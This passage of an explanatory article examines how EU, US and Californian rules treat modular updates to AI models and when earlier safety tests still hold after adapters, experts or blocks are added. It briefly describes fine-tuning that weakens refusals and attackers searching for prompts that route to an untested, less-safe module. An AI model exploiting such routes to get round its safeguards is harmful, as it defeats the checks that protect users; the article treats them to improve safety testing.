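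Recital 128 lists a change of "operating system or software architecture" among the changes that may affect compliance. Adding a transformer block might count as a change of software architecture, but the recital leaves unclear whether that term covers the internal structure of a neural network. Changes outside the weights can raise the same question. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes a case on general-purpose systems in high-risk fields and the addition of agentic capabilities (the ability to carry out tasks through other software).

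These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so adding a block to an older system could make the duties apply to it.

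The EU's 2026 amending regulation (on EUR-Lex) clarifies that an AI system counts as a safety component of a product depending on whether its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce certain risks. But new weights can give a system new abilities without changing its stated purpose.

### A third of the original compute

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that developers attach adapters to. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who must follow them. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original model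 did.

For transformers, the usual estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to change the weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Training an adapter for the same model on 10 million tokens takes at most

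6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

Reaching the threshold would take 500,000 such adapters, or nearly 1,400 years at one a day. The true number is higher, roughly 750,000, because training does not have to calculate changes for the frozen weights, which removes about two of the six operations.

Freshfields reports that if the modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original model took, it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. It would take about 69,000 of these adapters to reach the lower threshold.

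The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". It compares the compute used for the original training with the compute used for "the modification or fine-tuning", but doesn't make clear whether a series of updates counts as one modification. This hardly matters for small adapters, because even all their updates together use very little compute.

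Counting the training of separate experts together would affect whether they pass the threshold. Training FlexOlmo's public model, which has 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens took about 4.2 × 10²² operations. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens beside the frozen original, in a combined model of about 11.3 billion weights. That took at most 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 8% of the original. The total for all seven experts is at most 57%, or about 45% after subtracting the work that freezing saves, so they would pass the threshold together although none comes close alone. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the public model falls below the 10²³ operations that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. Responsibility would also be hard to assign, since seven different owners could do the training and the company that assembles the experts might do none.

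The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, anything the original developer later does to a model is part of that model's lifecycle and "never a new model". A developer could insert blocks into its own model for years without creating a new one under the guidelines, though it must keep the technical documentation up to date. A downstream company that passes the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

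Computation is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, although it is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it in advance. In experiments by Bach and colleagues, adapters weakened refusals after short rounds of training, which would normally use far less than a third of the original computation.

### State laws on modified frontier models

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to the entry *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The law covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

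Successive updates add up under SB 53, because its compute threshold covers the original training run and any later finetuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The 8-billion-parameter model above would remain below 1% of that threshold even after 500,000 adapters.

A model that is already over the limit needs a new report if it is "substantially modified", a term the law does not define. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough. A developer could count any new expert, or only changes that raise the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The law's focus on catastrophic risk favours the second approach. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the relevant harms as death or serious injury to more than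 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An adapter that only made a model worse at medical questions would be unlikely to count as substantial.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed the act on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, so it probably treats modified models similarly.

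### Which additions would trigger a rule

The table applies each rule to an addition that the maker did not plan in advance.

| Rule | What triggers it | A new adapter | A new expert or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | Yes, if it could have such an effect | The same test |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, once they apply | An effect on compliance, or a new intended purpose | Only if it has one of these effects | The same test, with a stronger case if it counts as a change of software architecture |
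| EU rules for companies that modify a general-purpose model | More than a third of the original training computation | Practically never | Only after very long training |
| EU rules for the original provider of that model | No threshold, because it remains the same model | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | A substantial modification of a frontier model | Depends on the developer's criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria |

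None of these triggers depends on whether the old weights stayed frozen, so even a perfectly isolated update is not automatically exempt. Evidence of isolation could still help show that performance or compliance is unaffected. The FDA's rules come closest to fully covering modular changes, because they apply to any change that could have a significant effect, whatever method the maker uses.

The EU's compute threshold has the opposite weakness, since some of the most consequential changes to a modular model require no training and so add nothing towards the one-third threshold. Examples include merging in a mismatched adapter, which did so much damage in the tests by Aharon and colleagues, and deleting an expert that has learned to refuse harmful requests.

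## What an earlier safety test still proves after an update

Evidence of isolation is useful to an auditor only if it shows that the updated model still performs the calculation the auditor tested. That calculation follows the old path, meaning the weights and connections that produced the model's behaviour before the update, all the way from the input to the final answer. An earlier result carries over exactly if three conditions hold:

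- The weights on the old path are identical.
- No new part feeds into that path.
- The same inputs still go to it.

If a path doubles its input and then multiplies by 3, an input of 1 gives 6. If an update changes the 3 to a 4, the answer becomes 8. If the weights stay the same but a new part adds 1 after the doubling, the answer becomes (2 + 1)·3 = 9. If the path is unchanged but a router sends the input to a new path that multiplies by 5, the user gets 5. Any one of these changes is enough to alter the answer, so a developer has to check for all three.

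"Weights" here means every stored number, including the biases and normalisation averages that can drift in a masked network. The software around the model has to stay the same too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete configuration to be deployed, because stored memories, tool policies and workflows can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

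Many language models choose their words partly at random, so an updated model matches the earlier one exactly only if it gives each possible answer the same probability as before. Test scores are an imprecise way to check this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 finetuned versions of two models and found that safety scores varied, often substantially, with the randomness of word choice and with the random seed used in training. Comparing a model's output probabilities on the same text before and after an update avoids the noise from word choice.

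### Eight designs compared

| Design | Old weights identical | Nothing new feeds in | Same inputs arrive | Growth per update | Task label | Safe to remove one update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the right label | A column, connected to every earlier one | Needed | Only the latest |
| PackNet | Yes | Yes, under the old mask | Yes, with the right label | An output layer and a slightly larger mask record | Needed | Only the latest |
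| HAT | Nearly | Nearly | Yes, with the right label | An output layer and one gate per unit | Needed | Only the weights no other task uses |
| AdaHAT | No | Nearly | Yes, with the right label | As for HAT | Needed | As for HAT, but its changes to older weights remain |
| Inserted blocks | Yes, if frozen | No | Yes | One or more blocks | Not needed | Only the latest, if it has its own blocks |
| Routed adapters | Yes, if frozen | Yes, if the router picks only one | Not guaranteed | An adapter and its routing data | Not needed | Yes, unless a later update reuses it |
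| Merged adapters | No | No separate part remains | Yes | None | Not needed | Rarely |
| FlexOlmo | Yes, if the router is untuned | No | No | An expert with over 4 billion weights and a router row | Not needed | Yes, if the router is untuned |

In designs that need a task label, an earlier test result holds only when the label is right, because a wrong label sends a question from that test through weights that nobody tested on it.

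HAT falls slightly short because its gates are only almost binary. Serrà and colleagues present partly open gates as an option for networks that should forget their oldest tasks to make room for new ones. Removing a task from HAT depends on how many weights only that task uses. Duan notes that a task may have no weights of its own, though he considers this very unlikely in a large network. His library reports how many weights it has erased.

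AdaHAT changes old weights on purpose. Wang and colleagues conclude that a full network's frozen weights "can be safely updated at small magnitudes", but they judge success by average accuracy. The size of the damage is also hard to predict. When they let every protected weight change at a fixed millionth of the normal rate, accuracy on old digit tasks fell by about a thousandth of a point. AdaHAT's rates are at most about ten times higher, yet it lost 14.7 points. When a condition fails, a developer therefore has to check the old result again, although it may be almost unchanged.

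Inserted blocks fail because they stand between the frozen weights and the answer. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* describes the effect of an old weight on the answer as a product:

effect on the answer = (effect of the old blocks' output on the answer) × (effect of the weight on the old blocks' output)

Freezing the old blocks keeps the same only how much a change in an old weight moves their output. Training can still change how much the new blocks amplify that movement. If a small change in an old weight moves the old blocks' output by 1, and training makes the new blocks triple that output, the answer moves by 3. Later blocks also learn to work with the output of earlier ones, so only the latest addition is safe to remove.

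Routed adapters would meet all three conditions if a reliable label chose the adapter. If a router chooses it, each update can send old inputs to a different adapter. Removing an adapter is usually safe because the others do not depend on it. In CLARE, however, a later task can reuse an old adapter in some layers, so removing that adapter would also remove part of what the later task uses.

Merging an adapter into a network changes the network's old weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a merged stack of adapters "may erase the safety assumptions under which each component was evaluated". Subtracting an adapter later may not fix this. Suppose a weight starts at 2 and the first merge raises it to 2.4. A second adapter, trained on the merged model, then raises it to 2.7. Subtracting the first adapter's 0.4 leaves 2.3, which is the original weight plus the 0.3 that the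 second adapter learned when the weight was 2.4.

Adding a new FlexOlmo expert can change both the routing and the mixed output, even though the old experts stay the same. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, with scores of 3 and 2 and outputs of 10 and 4. Their shares are 73% and 27%, so the layer outputs 8.4. If a new expert scores 2.5 and outputs 0, it replaces the lower-scoring expert, the shares become 62% and 38%, and the layer's output drops to 6.2.

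A prompt is certain to be unaffected only if the router never picks the new expert for any of its tokens in any layer. For a 500-token prompt in a 32-layer model, the router makes 16,000 such choices. If it picked the new expert in one choice out of 1,000, and the choices were independent, only about one prompt in nine million would avoid the new expert. Shi and colleagues also found that different layers use different combinations of experts, so checking one layer is not enough. After adding an expert, the developer should rerun the whole test.

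### Retesting after a router changes

Suppose a model has frozen adapters and a router that picks exactly one of them for each prompt, and the developer has tested it for safety on 1,000 prompts. An update then adds an adapter. The developer first runs the router alone on all 1,000 prompts, which takes little computation if the router comes before the model's first block. The router sends 980 prompts to the same adapters as before and 20 to the new one.

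All three conditions hold for the 980 prompts, so their earlier test results still apply. For the other 20, the developer has to generate new answers and score them. If the router blended several adapters instead, all 1,000 prompts would need retesting.

The split also limits how far the total score can move. If the old model handled 950 prompts properly, including 19 of the 20, then 931 good results still hold and the new score must lie between 93.1% and 95.1%. But this narrow range can hide a large change in one subject. Suppose the 20 redirected prompts belong to a group of 25 about biological weapons, and the old model handled 24 of them properly. The score for that group could fall from 96% to 20%.

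Twenty prompts are also too few to judge the new adapter. Even if it handles all 20 properly, its true failure rate on such prompts could plausibly be as high as 14%. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300 prompts without a failure. If the router sends 2% of fresh prompts to the new adapter, finding 300 would mean screening about 15,000. The developer also needs further tests on the adapter's own subject, which the old suite may hardly cover.

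The comparison covers 980 particular prompts, not 98% of everything users will write. If the test prompts were a random sample of real requests, the true share of requests going to the new adapter would probably be between 1.3% and 3.1%. But test suites are rarely random samples, and the new feature may attract people to the product, so the real share could be much higher. An attacker can also search for wording that reaches the new adapter. The developer therefore has to keep sampling real requests, recording their routes and testing the answers. In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the next input, so a change of route can affect later turns even if an old adapter handles them.

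Over time, less of the original audit applies. If each update redirected a random 2% of the prompts, only about 36% would still have their original route after 50 updates. Later tests would give the developer current results for the rest, but different people may have run those tests at different times and to different standards.

### Old faults and new modules

An intact old path is no evidence that the new module is safe, because training on even harmless data can weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that as few as 100 examples can be enough. If the old path refuses a dangerous request but the new one complies, a determined user can get an answer by finding the new path.

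Freezing preserves old faults as well as old safeguards. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) trained networks on ten image tasks in sequence. In a biased task, half of the classes appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale, so a network could use colour as a shortcut. The researchers measured this bias by switching only the colouring of images that a network had classified correctly and counting how many it then got wrong.

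When only the first of ten tasks was biased, the colour bias still affected the tenth, even though the nine later tasks were unbiased. The effect was strongest in methods set to favour stability. In two-task tests, ordinary finetuning also passed on the colour bias. It did not always preserve a gender bias learned from photographs of faces, so forgetting sometimes removes a fault. Because PackNet isolates the weights used for earlier tasks, a biased later task could not affect its predictions on them, but it could affect those of methods that keep changing old weights.

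Lee and colleagues then tried a repair on sequences in which every task had a random level of bias. They stored a set of images balanced between colour and greyscale, and retrained only the output layers on it at the end. With 2,000 stored images, the average bias measure fell from 28.0% to 16.8% for Learning without Forgetting. For PackNet it fell from 34.0% to 29.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the features below the output layers may still be biased. The repair also changes the output layers of old tasks, so those tasks need new tests even when it reduces bias.

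A deeper repair can damage later modules that depend on the faulty part. In the earlier example of a progressive network, a unit in a new column computes 3·1 + 0.5·2 = 4, where the 2 comes from an old column. If a developer corrects the old column so that it outputs 0, the new unit computes 3 instead of 4, even though its own column is unchanged. Correcting the third of ten columns would invalidate the tests of that column and of all seven after it. The same applies to PackNet, where every task uses the weights of all earlier tasks. HAT's masks are more helpful because they show which other tasks use a given weight.

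The developer could instead train a corrected column for users of the old task and leave the faulty one in place for later columns to read. Every later test would remain valid, but the network would gain another column, and later columns would still have any fault they had already absorbed.

Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, found that ordinary unlearning methods damaged the tasks a continually trained model was supposed to keep, and that removed tasks resurfaced during later training. One reason, according to *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), is that each removal changes the starting point of the next update, which may reactivate what the removal had suppressed. A test showing that a dangerous skill is gone therefore needs repeating after later updates, unless those updates meet the three conditions.

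### The case for one consolidated model

Developers can avoid this record-keeping by training one model on everything and testing it in full before each release. Such a model needs no router or task labels and does not grow with every update. Developers can correct a fault anywhere in the model without working out which modules depend on the part they change. They also test the exact system people will use, including how it handles requests that mix subjects. Training can be simpler too, since Mallya and Lazebnik report that PackNet's pruning and retraining took about 1.5 times as long as simple finetuning.

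The drawback is that every old result becomes uncertain at once. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open language models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the five main comparisons, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the HumanEval programming problems analyzed, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of these. An average score can rise despite such losses.

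No single warning sign reliably identified the lost answers. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple maths, while differences between the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder maths and code. A developer therefore can't safely repeat only a few old tests. Sheng and Lu suggest sending high-risk inputs back to the old model, but that requires keeping both models and adding a router, which brings back much of the complexity that consolidation was meant to avoid.

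Returning entirely to the old version also has drawbacks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used language models to judge whether documents answered search queries. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

Stored evidence can sometimes replace part of a retest. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, studied small programs that choose which parts of a screenshot a model enlarges before it clicks. After switching to a larger Claude model, they showed the new model the enlarged views that the old one had chosen. This took one request per task, while rerunning a program took two to four.

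This shortcut estimated the programs' average benefit well on the 71% to 89% of tasks where the new model's click agreed with its own unaided click and had not moved far from the old model's. It underestimated the benefit mainly where none of the old enlarged views contained the target. Keeping the old decisions about which programs to use matched the best possible choice in three of four settings. The main reason to retest, however, is to catch programs that change from helpful to harmful or the reverse. No program detectably did so in this experiment, so it could not show whether the shortcut would catch such a change.

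Whether reusing earlier test results is worthwhile depends on how much work each test takes. With 10,000 test prompts and 50 releases, a consolidated model has to produce 500,000 answers. A modular system that redirects 2% of the prompts at each update and needs 300 extra prompts for each new adapter produces 500 answers per update, or 25,000 in all. If software generates and scores the answers, this 20-fold reduction may matter less than the simplicity of a single model. It matters much more when doctors or weapons experts have to judge every answer.

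A developer can also combine the two approaches by adding modules between major releases, then consolidating them and repeating the full test at each major release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar division for robots, with targeted tests after minor changes and a re-evaluation of the whole system after changes to its core behaviour. For the tests between releases, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of cases that includes past failures and runs automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates or main documents change.

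The developer should decide in advance when an old test result stops being valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) state the model version and conditions it covers and the events that require a new assessment. For a modular system, those events could include any change to a weight on the old path, any new connection into that path and any change in the route that test prompts take. Reusing old results suits products with clearly separate functions, such as a robot with a fixed list of jobs, because a reliable label can keep old inputs on their old path. A full retest at each major release is safer for a general chat assistant, because its users mix subjects freely.
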